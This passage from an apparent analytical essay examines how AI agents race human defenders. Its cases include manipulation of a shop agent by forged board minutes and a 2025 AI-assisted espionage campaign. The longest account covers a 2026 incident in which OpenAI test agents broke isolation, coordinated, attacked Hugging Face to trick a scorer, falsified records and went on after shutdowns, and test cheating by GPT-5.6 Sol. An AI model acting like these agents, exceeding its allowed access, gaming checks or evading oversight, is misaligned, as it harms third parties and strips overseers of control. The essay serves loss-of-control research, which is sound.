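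The bot then improved a great deal, which OpenAI (2019) attributes mainly to eight times as much training computation. Between October 2018 and April 2019, it played four professional teams two to four times each and won all 12 games, including two against the reigning world champions.

Looking further ahead also helped. In training, a reward counts for slightly less with each step that passes before it arrives. If a step lasts $T$ seconds and each one multiplies the reward's value by $\gamma$, the agent's horizon is:

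$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

Horizon here means how far ahead outcomes count for an agent. With steps of 0.133 seconds and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. When Berner and colleagues resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest they tried (six to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five for just over three days to find out whether anyone could beat it reliably. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, but OpenAI Five also won about 99% of the rest.

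GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came six hours and nine minutes into the event, after 459 games. Overall, 29 teams won 42 games. One team won ten and the other 28 shared 32, so at least 24 teams won only once.

The team with ten wins had found a repeatable method. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, its players avoided group fights and attacked buildings in parts of the map where the bots weren't. They escaped using invisibility, which the bots handled badly, and bought items for damaging buildings so they could destroy the main one quickly once it was exposed. They won largely by avoiding fights, where quick reactions help most.

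OpenAI Five couldn't adapt to players' tactics during the event because OpenAI had switched off its learning, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. Every team faced the same version, and players shared what they found on Reddit and Discord. Even so, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. He thought further training could teach the bot to deal with invisibility but couldn't fix the parts of its play that programmers had scripted. OpenAI retired it as a competitor, so nobody learned how long the method behind the ten wins would have kept working.

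Players spent an average of two and a half hours on the event, and one spent nearly 30 hours. The bot had needed the equivalent of 45,000 years of play to reach its final level. People learn from far fewer games, but a program that can practise against itself gets through them much faster. This one averaged 250 years of play a day. The 2017 bot's developers needed only days to counter Pajkatt's trick once they knew about it.

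### AlphaStar and the flying transport

In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with MaNa's 390, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. In short bursts, though, it sometimes performed useful actions faster than either player. DeepMind also picked a different agent for each game from a pool it had trained, so a player who spotted a weakness in one game might not meet it in the next.

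Five weeks after his defeat, MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live exhibition game. He kept sending a flying transport to raid its base, and AlphaStar kept bringing units back to defend. A commenter in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* wrote that AlphaStar responded exactly the same way each time, and that MaNa noticed and took advantage. Another commenter, on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, said AlphaStar could have built a single fighter to shoot the transport down but instead chased it with three units that can't shoot at flying targets.

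On this account, MaNa found the weakness within minutes during the game. But his opponent had changed too, so the game isn't a clean test of adaptation. DeepMind had trained this prototype for only seven days and made it move a camera around the map, as people do, instead of seeing everything at once. It did almost as well as the unrestricted version in DeepMind's internal ratings, but those came from games against other AlphaStar agents, which may never have tried such raids.

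Some spectators drew the opposite conclusion from the first ten games. One commenter thought AlphaStar had shown that a player doesn't need to out-think an opponent, because with good enough execution it doesn't matter what the opponent thinks. This argument for speed fits AlphaStar's ten wins better than its loss.

DeepMind addressed this by adding adaptive opponents to the training. Of the 12 agents it trained together for the next version, nine were *exploiters*, trained to find strategies that beat the others. The three main agents had to learn to withstand these strategies. The exploiters did automatically what the public had done to OpenAI Five, except that the main agents could keep learning.

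DeepMind also limited the new version to 22 actions in any five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues were surprised that raising this limit in training made the agent worse. They suggest that it may have refined its small-scale fighting instead of learning varied strategies. TLO, who worked with DeepMind on the limits, told Rock Paper Shotgun (*We spoke to Google about their AI*) that a single perfectly executed attack often decided the game before the limits, and that strategies became more diverse soon afterwards. An agent that can win through speed may therefore learn less about the rest of the game, which would help an opponent who finds a way to make speed irrelevant.

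The new version was rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the game's official server. It played anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to study it, and Vinyals and colleagues say that the results don't directly measure how well it would hold up against people who played it repeatedly to find a weakness. DeepMind had to stop one round of testing early because the system had lost its anonymity after 50 games. MaNa said in DeepMind's later *AlphaStar* post (2019) that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

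Jaderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, report a similar success in a capture-the-flag game. Their agents, designed to reason on several timescales at once, won more often than strong human players in a tournament. A tournament win rate doesn't by itself show how the agents would do against people who had studied them.

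### A slow trap in Go

Go players take turns, so quick reactions give no advantage, but a program can use its speed to examine far more positions than a person. KataGo and Leela Zero normally beat even top professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained another program to find strategies that defeat such systems. One of the researchers, an expert player, then used a strategy the program had found.

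In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacker places a small group where the program is likely to surround it with a ring of its own stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. The program doesn't protect the ring until it is too late. In one recorded game, the human had the outline in place by move 41, finished a loose encirclement by move 133, and captured the ring at move 237.

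"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" reports that one of its authors beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when the programs examined 100,000 positions before each move. The same author won 14 of 15 games against another KataGo-based program, then the strongest on a popular Go server, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. The programs lost despite all that computation because they misjudged the positions they examined.

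People needed another program to find this weakness in the Go programs, but a person could then exploit it without a computer's help. The Go programs didn't learn between games, so the same strategy kept working.

KataGo's developer later trained it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this only partly worked. The researchers retrained their attacking program against KataGo's December 2023 version, and the attacker won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Another variant of the attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

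These win rates are lower than those of the original attack, so the training made the program harder to exploit. But a year and a half after the first paper, attackers could still find variants that a human player would have handled easily. Pajkatt's trick took just days to fix because the bot only needed to practise against one item. The Go programs still seem to lack a general understanding of ring-shaped groups, even after training on examples of particular rings.

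### Talking a shop agent into losses

Language-model agents can fail in a way that game-playing programs can't, because people can talk to them. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* describes the first version, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claudius had instructions to make a profit and not go bankrupt. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices, and talk to customers on Slack.

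The shop lost money at first. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers, among other changes, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reports that business improved significantly, but says a wide gap remains between a capable agent and a completely robust one.

In 2025, *Wall Street Journal* journalists tested a newsroom vending machine run by an AI agent called Claudius, with a second agent, Seymour Cash, acting as chief executive. One staff member told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero, according to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025).

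Another journalist later forged a document saying the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newsroom's employees. She also faked minutes of a board meeting suspending Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed these on to Seymour, which gave in after the two discussed them, according to the *Journal*'s report, republished by To Vima. Everything became free again. The team ended the trial after three weeks, Futurism reports.

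Claudius's speed did not help here because a shop agent waits for its customers to write. The journalists could take as long as they liked over each message and see its effect before trying another. They also needed only one lie to succeed, so the agents had to recognise every one. The second agent added little protection because it heard the false story from the agent it was supervising. Checking with a person it already had reason to trust would have been safer.

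Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have broken down because its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) had filled up with instructions and conversations. That would be a failure of coherence. But the forged minutes might also have fooled an agent that remembered everything, because it would still have had to judge whether they were genuine. A newer model may be better at that, but this trial can't show how much better.

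### Lessons for agents that learn during a task

People took very different amounts of time to find these weaknesses. MaNa apparently took minutes and the winning Dota teams took hours or days, while the Go players needed a specially trained program. If the engineers at the software company have three hours to stop an agent, only the fastest of these discoveries would come in time.

The players could also lose and try again. The public lost 459 games to OpenAI Five before anyone won, and each defeat took less than an hour. A company may not get a second attempt against an agent that copies itself to servers nobody can find. Its engineers' best chance to benefit from people's ability to adapt is therefore before an incident, by letting testers spend weeks trying to defeat the same agent in a closed copy of the network. The Go results suggest that the testers should use AI to help find its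 weaknesses. This works only if the agent in the real incident behaves like the one they tested.

Tricks that depend on an opponent repeating itself are probably the least likely to carry over to language-model agents. OpenAI Five and the Go programs couldn't learn from one game to the next, but a language-model agent that keeps a record of its work might notice after the second raid that it was falling for the same trick. However, AlphaStar could also remember earlier events in its game against MaNa, so an agent may remember a trick and still fail to counter it.

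An agent that learns during a task can also learn things that aren't true. The newsroom staff succeeded because Claudius updated its beliefs about who was in charge. Engineers could mislead an agent in the same way by sending it false messages. This would be harder if the agent were trying to escape, because it could ignore people altogether, while a shop agent has to answer its customers.

Blind spots like the one in Go may carry over better. An agent that misjudges a kind of situation will keep misjudging it no matter how often it replans, and may not detect the error until it has lost. Defenders could, in principle, steer a fast agent into such a situation. But the Go attackers knew exactly which program they faced and could play it as often as they liked, whereas engineers dealing with an unfamiliar agent at night wouldn't know its blind spots.

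Agents can study people in the same way. A program found the Go trap, and DeepMind's exploiter agents learned to beat AlphaStar without human help. A company's response to an incident often follows a written procedure, with the same people making the same checks in the same order. An agent that had read the procedure could rehearse against it thousands of times and predict how the engineers would react.

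## What limited agents in real and simulated network intrusions

Unlike people who played against AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, the owners of a network may not know that they have an opponent. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked for days before anybody tried to stop them. The companies involved have published detailed accounts of that incident and of a spying operation in 2025. In both cases, persistence and numbers could also help explain the agents' success, besides speed and foresight. A *persistent* agent keeps trying after many failures, and many agents can work at once.

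### A fast agent with human planners

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its Claude models against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At the operation's busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, at several operations a second.

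People kept a few decisions for themselves. They chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided what data to keep. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. If the operator spent more time on the longer jobs, Claude worked 18 to 30 minutes for every minute the operator did.

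These figures don't show how much the operators slowed Claude down. An operator may approve a step in two minutes, but if the operator is asleep, the agent may wait all night. Claude's speed relative to the companies it attacked is also unknown, because Anthropic describes the attackers' working times but not the targets' responses.

Claude could resume a campaign after several days without an operator reconstructing what had happened, because it kept records of its progress and the attackers' software stored the state of each attack and decided when to begin the next phase. Files and ordinary software therefore kept much of the operation coherent, as in the StarCraft experiments, where a program held Jev to its spending plan. People set the long-range aims. The attackers also seem to have passed their access to other teams for longer operations, so Claude may not have been responsible for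 staying inside a network for months.

Claude contributed mainly speed and the ability to work on many targets at once. The case shows that a fast agent can be useful to patient people, but it is weak evidence about an agent that must make and follow its own long-range plan.

Claude's mistakes also limited the operation. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent working alone could waste days on a plan that depended on a password that didn't work.

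Anthropic stopped the operation by banning the attackers' accounts over the ten days it spent investigating. It could do this because the attackers were using its model on computers they didn't control. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, so continuing for longer made the attackers easier to find. But Anthropic could see requests aimed at all the targets, while each target could see only its own network. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began, so it is unclear how long the attackers went unnoticed or whether working more slowly would have helped them.

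### Five days in July

No human directed the agents in the 2026 incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

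Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning on OpenAI's premises. They found that many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. These agents looked to Hugging Face for data that might show how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them anyway. Most of the times given below come from their reconstruction.

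| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, late evening | An agent sets up the main message board |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent reads files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands there |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
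| 19–20 July | OpenAI receives an alert, investigates and begins containment |

The agents had a narrow aim. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces a statement that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to this kind of test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. The incident therefore shows how far agents can get in a few days, but not how they would behave if they were trying to stay out of human control for years.

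### How much the numbers mattered

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to the passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for 11 July, the busiest day, or one every 11 seconds.

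This isn't very fast for such a large group. On the busiest day, the 700 agents averaged about 11 recorded actions each. They certainly did much more, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, and many agents spent their time on other projects. Still, the group's combined recorded pace is close to that of the single agent at the software company, which acts every 30 seconds.

Two agents made the three discoveries that gave access to Hugging Face, which are listed in the table. The other agents were useful because they had tried many different approaches and could exploit a discovery as soon as someone posted it. Hundreds of agents changed projects on 11 July. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack.

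Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones, mostly in the effort to trick the scorer, that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, so agents that had nearly exhausted their computing budgets ran them for the benefit of the rest. An agent working alone couldn't use what it learned from an experiment that ruined its own chances.

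But the investigators also say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents duplicated each other's work and sometimes came into conflict. The investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand very long records, and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Having many agents probably increased the group's chance of finding a way in, but this incident can't show whether ten agents would have found one a few days later.

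### Persistence without much foresight

The agents set up the message board before they had any plan to attack Hugging Face. On 9 July, one agent noticed a restricted dataset there and asked whether anybody could get access. Another found credentials the next day, and most of the group joined only after an agent showed it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Each discovery led to the next step, much as we would expect if the case for fast replanning is right.

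The agents kept to the same general objective for days, which required them to act coherently as a group. An agent with a large budget became a coordinator after taking over notes from the agent that had set up the board. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

OpenAI says its models rarely gave up on the test's tasks. The 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. This is consistent with persistence leading agents to the board, but an agent that works longer also has more chances to find it by accident.

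About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show whether the research model was more likely to take part, because that also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

The agents also persisted when they had no need to. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the investigation, says that within four hours they found a way to cheat that gave them the correct answer to any task. But they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to pass it by deception, and attacked another company in the process. Better judgement on the first night would have helped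 them more than greater speed.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran agents on the same test with the instructions and software from its coding product, and their tendency to break into other systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This suggests that the incident depended at least as much on the agents' willingness to leave their assigned task as on their speed or planning horizon. The result is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because people who want to escape detection would choose agents without such restraints.

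### Short-lived agents and the notes they leave

OpenAI had already interrupted an earlier group of agents on 5 July by taking offline the service they were using for messages. The next day, it switched to a new copy with none of the old messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 17:00 on 8 July, about 20 hours after the first new run in the investigators' data began, agents were exchanging messages again.

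This apparently fast adaptation to people's response was partly something the models had learned before. OpenAI says it had trained the research model while agents were using an earlier message board. The new agents only needed to look for help in the way that training had encouraged. They didn't need to remember the shutdown or work out how to recover from it.

On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. This is the best evidence in either incident that short-lived agents with good notes can continue a task that none of them could finish. Agents whose memories reverted to an earlier state when the system reset their working environment show the same thing on a smaller scale, because their messages stayed on the board.

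An escape may therefore require less coherence from each agent than those who argue for a long horizon assume. But the agents in July shared an objective because OpenAI had given them the same kind of test. Agents doing unrelated jobs would have less reason to carry on each other's work. The agents also relied on notes that people could have removed if they had known where to look.

### Two delays at OpenAI

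OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the service they were using for messages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the security test, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. The service failed under the load on 4 July. A second alert followed on 5 July, and OpenAI took the service offline that day.

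The response delay was therefore eight days, although the first alert had arrived within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert as one of several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI adds that its incident-response leaders didn't understand the message board's significance at the time.

The second delay began on 8 July, when agents got onto the internet again. OpenAI received no alert that led it to act until 19 July. Its staff then moved quickly, and in the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI connected the activity with the attack that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. It finished shutting down the research model on 25 July, and found and stopped one more low-traffic version of a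 related model on 29 July.

In June, people noticed early but made a poor decision, and in July they noticed late but acted within hours. Greater speed would have helped the agents little in either case, because they already had more than a week. They might have had enough time even at a fifth of the speed. Better monitoring alone would have helped in July but not in June, when somebody had already read the alert.

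### Where speed probably made a difference

Hugging Face responded much faster than OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the agents moved through its systems over a weekend and that the company detected them "earlier this week". Staff therefore probably recognised the intrusion on the Monday or shortly before.

The agents first ran their own commands at Hugging Face at about 16:00 on Saturday, and the last action the company recovered was 46 hours later. According to OpenAI, the agents needed less than 13 hours to go from access to one machine to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. At a quarter of the speed, this would have taken up to 52 hours, and Hugging Face would probably have shut them out first. Speed seems to have mattered here in a way it didn't at OpenAI.

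This comparison assumes that slower agents would have triggered the same response at the same time. They might have escaped notice for longer because they would have produced fewer signals each hour. If the attack had begun on a Tuesday morning, the response might have come sooner, and even 13 hours could have been too slow.

The table compares how long the agents and people took. Its rows measure different things, so they show only the general scale of the delays.

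| Case | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Spying operation, 2025 | 1–4 hours for an example intrusion | 10 days to investigate and ban accounts |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Administrator access a day before the first alert | 8 days from that alert to shutdown |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Under 13 hours to spread from one machine | About 46 hours from first command to last recorded action |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Internet access about a day after testing resumed | 11 days to an effective alert, then about a day to begin containment |

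The software company's three-hour response delay is short compared with these. Its engineers also receive a clear alert on the first night and believe it, an advantage that people in the real cases often lacked.

Hugging Face's response didn't stop most of the agents, though. Many had already stopped at about 01:30 on Sunday, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think some outside process probably ended the runs, because so many agents stopped together and none seem to have expected it.

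Activity fell sharply after the group lost its coordinators, though its failure to find what it was looking for may also have contributed. The remaining agents still took thousands of actions at Hugging Face before the company shut them out, which suggests that the attack didn't depend entirely on central planning. Without the unexplained stop, the group might have got further, or it might have given up anyway.

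Some of the remaining agents responded poorly when Hugging Face shut them out. One assumed that a service it had been using was overloaded and decided to wait. Another reported to the group that its access no longer worked. Neither example shows an agent recognising that people had found it and changing its plans to stay hidden. But these were only a few agents, and they had already lost their coordinators. Other agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

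### Defenders with AI of their own

AI helped Hugging Face notice the attack. The company uses language models to separate important security signals from routine noise, and connections between these signals revealed the intrusion. AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to establish what had happened and which credentials the attackers had touched. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

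That speed didn't automatically help stop the attack. AI can analyse a weekend's events in an hour on Monday, but that is too late to help anyone during the weekend. After the attack, the company changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that part of the delay came between the software's detection and a person's response.

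The commercial models that Hugging Face's defenders tried first also refused to help, because their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack data. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and now recommends that defenders prepare such a model before an incident. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without those safeguards.

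The investigation also showed the risks of relying on AI to reconstruct an attack. The three investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days, and their analysis agents missed data, invented differences between datasets, and sometimes accepted the attackers' own descriptions of their actions. The investigators say humans with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but reading the records in six days would have been impossible without AI.

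The value of such an investigation depends on whether the records are accurate. The agents tried to falsify their records to deceive the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% had succeeded in places. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. If agents learn to falsify records reliably, defenders will lose the advantage of studying an attack slowly afterwards.

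A faster defence would check each action before it takes effect. OpenAI has a system in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission, then blocks them or asks a person. In a test on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every case. An agent can't get around this kind of check by finishing before people respond, because the action doesn't happen until the reviewer allows it. But the agents in July hadn't been working against this reviewer, so the test doesn't show how it would perform against agents that were trying to get past it.

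### Attackers in general, and a network without defenders

Microsoft (2026) says in its annual security report that AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, the speedup applies to several steps attackers take after breaking in, such as finding passwords and taking data. The researchers quoted there say none of the methods are new and the immediate problem is the increase in scale and speed.

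Most of these attackers are still people using AI. IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen* reports Microsoft's finding that humans directed the decisive steps in most of the campaigns it observed. The trend is therefore much stronger evidence that speed helps an attacker who already has a plan, as in the 2025 spying operation, than that speed can replace a plan.

Some attacks appear to involve humans less. Microsoft's report describes a July 2026 attack as the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion. But an attack can be automated without requiring much planning. If it succeeds within hours against a company that never notices, its success is little evidence of how an agent would cope with weeks of opposition.

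Defenders also repair weaknesses too slowly. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that Microsoft expects known but unrepaired weaknesses to accumulate for several years. An agent that tries many networks can exploit this backlog without acting especially fast or planning especially far ahead on any one of them. Persistence and the number of networks it tries help it most here, because it needs to find only one that nobody has repaired.

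The same report describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over an entire simulated company network in a 32-step attack. They were the first models to show they might be able to carry out such complex attacks by themselves. Open models, which anyone can run, trail closed ones by about seven months in this kind of work.

An agent has to stay coherent to complete 32 dependent steps. If a single failure ended the attempt, it would need to get each step right about 97.9% of the time to have a 50% chance of finishing.

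But nobody was defending the network. In terms of the race model, the test measured whether an agent could avoid fatal errors and left out the chance that people would notice and stop it, so a slow agent could do as well as a fast one unless the time limit was tight. We also can't tell from the result whether an agent would change its plan if somebody revoked its password halfway through.

Even modest opposition could change the outcome considerably. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping an agent at each of the 32 steps, the agent would complete the attack only about 19% of the time, even if it never made a mistake.

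## Which capability trend to track as an indicator of loss of control

In most measurements of AI agents, as in that simulated network, nobody is trying to stop the agent. This makes it hard to choose an *indicator* of loss of control, a measurement that warns people in time to prevent it. A good indicator would rise as the danger rises, and it would be measurable on each new model early enough for companies to strengthen their defences. The number of servers that agents have taken over without permission, for example, is closely related to the danger but rises too late to be a warning. Neither the developer nor the model should be able to change the indicator without changing the danger.

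METR's task horizon is the obvious indicator for people who think an agent must be coherent to escape, while those who think speed is enough would measure how fast agents act. Three other measures draw on both views.

| Candidate | Includes speed | Includes opponents | Regular public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | No | No | Yes |
| Raw speed | Yes | No | Only snapshots |
| Time to reach an objective, divided by defenders' time | Yes | Only their delay | No |
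| Success against people who adapt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reliability over long undertakings | No | No | Only at 80% success |

### METR's task horizon

The best argument for tracking the task horizon is that it measures what agents are bad at. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. If that weakness is what keeps agents from escaping, a lengthening horizon means the weakness is disappearing.

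The task horizon also has a record going back years. The first three values below come from METR's January update (2026), published before METR corrected a calculation error. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% task horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
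| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

In January, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 on the corrected data.

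A steady trend can help people anticipate when AI will reach a given horizon. To grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, or a month of work, the horizon must double about 3.4 times. That would take ten months at the fastest of these rates and 22 months at the slowest. But even people who follow the trend closely can underestimate it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

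A 50% chance of finishing a month of work may be too high a threshold for raising an alarm. If an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, METR's curve gives an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours about a 12% chance of completing a month-long task. That might be enough for an agent that could try many networks. This is a reason to worry about low success rates, but the 12% figure is not a reliable estimate because it extends the curve far beyond the tasks METR has tested.

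The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the recent rate of growth, an alarm set at a particular horizon could therefore go off about five months early or late.

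### The ceiling, and a model that cheated

METR also has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its tracker lists three recent models without a published horizon, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

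Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon hard to measure. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's 50% horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than a year and a half of growth at the recent rate.

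This is a serious weakness in a warning sign, because the measurement became useless just when a model was ignoring its instructions. But the cheating rate is itself informative. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the behaviour was so obvious, because people would probably catch more serious problems too. It would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

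METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It tried to raise the ceiling on what it can measure by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful.

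To escape, an AI agent would need to break into systems and stay hidden from the engineers. It can check at once whether a password works, but it can't easily check whether the engineers have become suspicious. Automatically scored tasks are more like testing a password, so longer horizons on them are better evidence about breaking in than about staying hidden.

METR's benchmark tasks still don't include the engineers who would defend a network. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites this as one of several reasons to think the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will pose severe risks. That goes too far, because an agent that can't complete a long attack on an undefended network is unlikely to complete one on a defended network. A short horizon is therefore some reason for reassurance about long attacks, but the benchmark doesn't show that an agent with a long horizon could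 beat people.

### Raw speed

The task horizon doesn't measure how long an agent takes to finish a job, so two agents can look equally capable even if one needs a night and the other needs a week. Engineers who take three days to respond could stop only the slower one. This is the best argument for tracking speed separately.

No one seems to regularly publish how many seconds agents take per decision or how many hours they take per completed task. METR, for example, gives no exact times.

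Existing measurements show why a trend in speed would be hard to establish. In tests by Pan and colleagues, models' average response times ranged from a quarter of a second to 19 seconds, a 76-fold difference. Even two language models that their makers promoted as fast differed widely, taking 1.6 and 7.7 seconds. A company can also make an agent much faster without releasing a new model, by using better hardware or allowing it less time to reason, so an indicator based on speed could change suddenly and give little warning.

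Speed on short tasks may also be a poor guide to speed on long ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's earlier tests, agents often solved simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fell behind as the tasks got harder and the budgets larger. A speed ratio measured over a few minutes could therefore exaggerate an agent's advantage in a long escape.

The nearest thing to a long record comes from tests in which models must answer without first writing out any reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5 can answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and that this length has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Because the length is in human time, it shows how much a model can do when it has to answer immediately, but not how many seconds the model takes. The ability to act well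 without stopping to think is growing much more slowly than METR's horizon, which grows about sevenfold a year at its recent rate.

People who favour tracking the task horizon can reply that agents are already fast enough to beat the weakest defences. OpenAI took eight days to act on its first alert in June 2026, and an agent twice as fast would hardly have been more dangerous in that case. Extra speed matters most when an agent would otherwise finish shortly after people could stop it, and identifying those cases requires measuring how quickly people respond as well as how fast the agent works.

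### How two agents can change places

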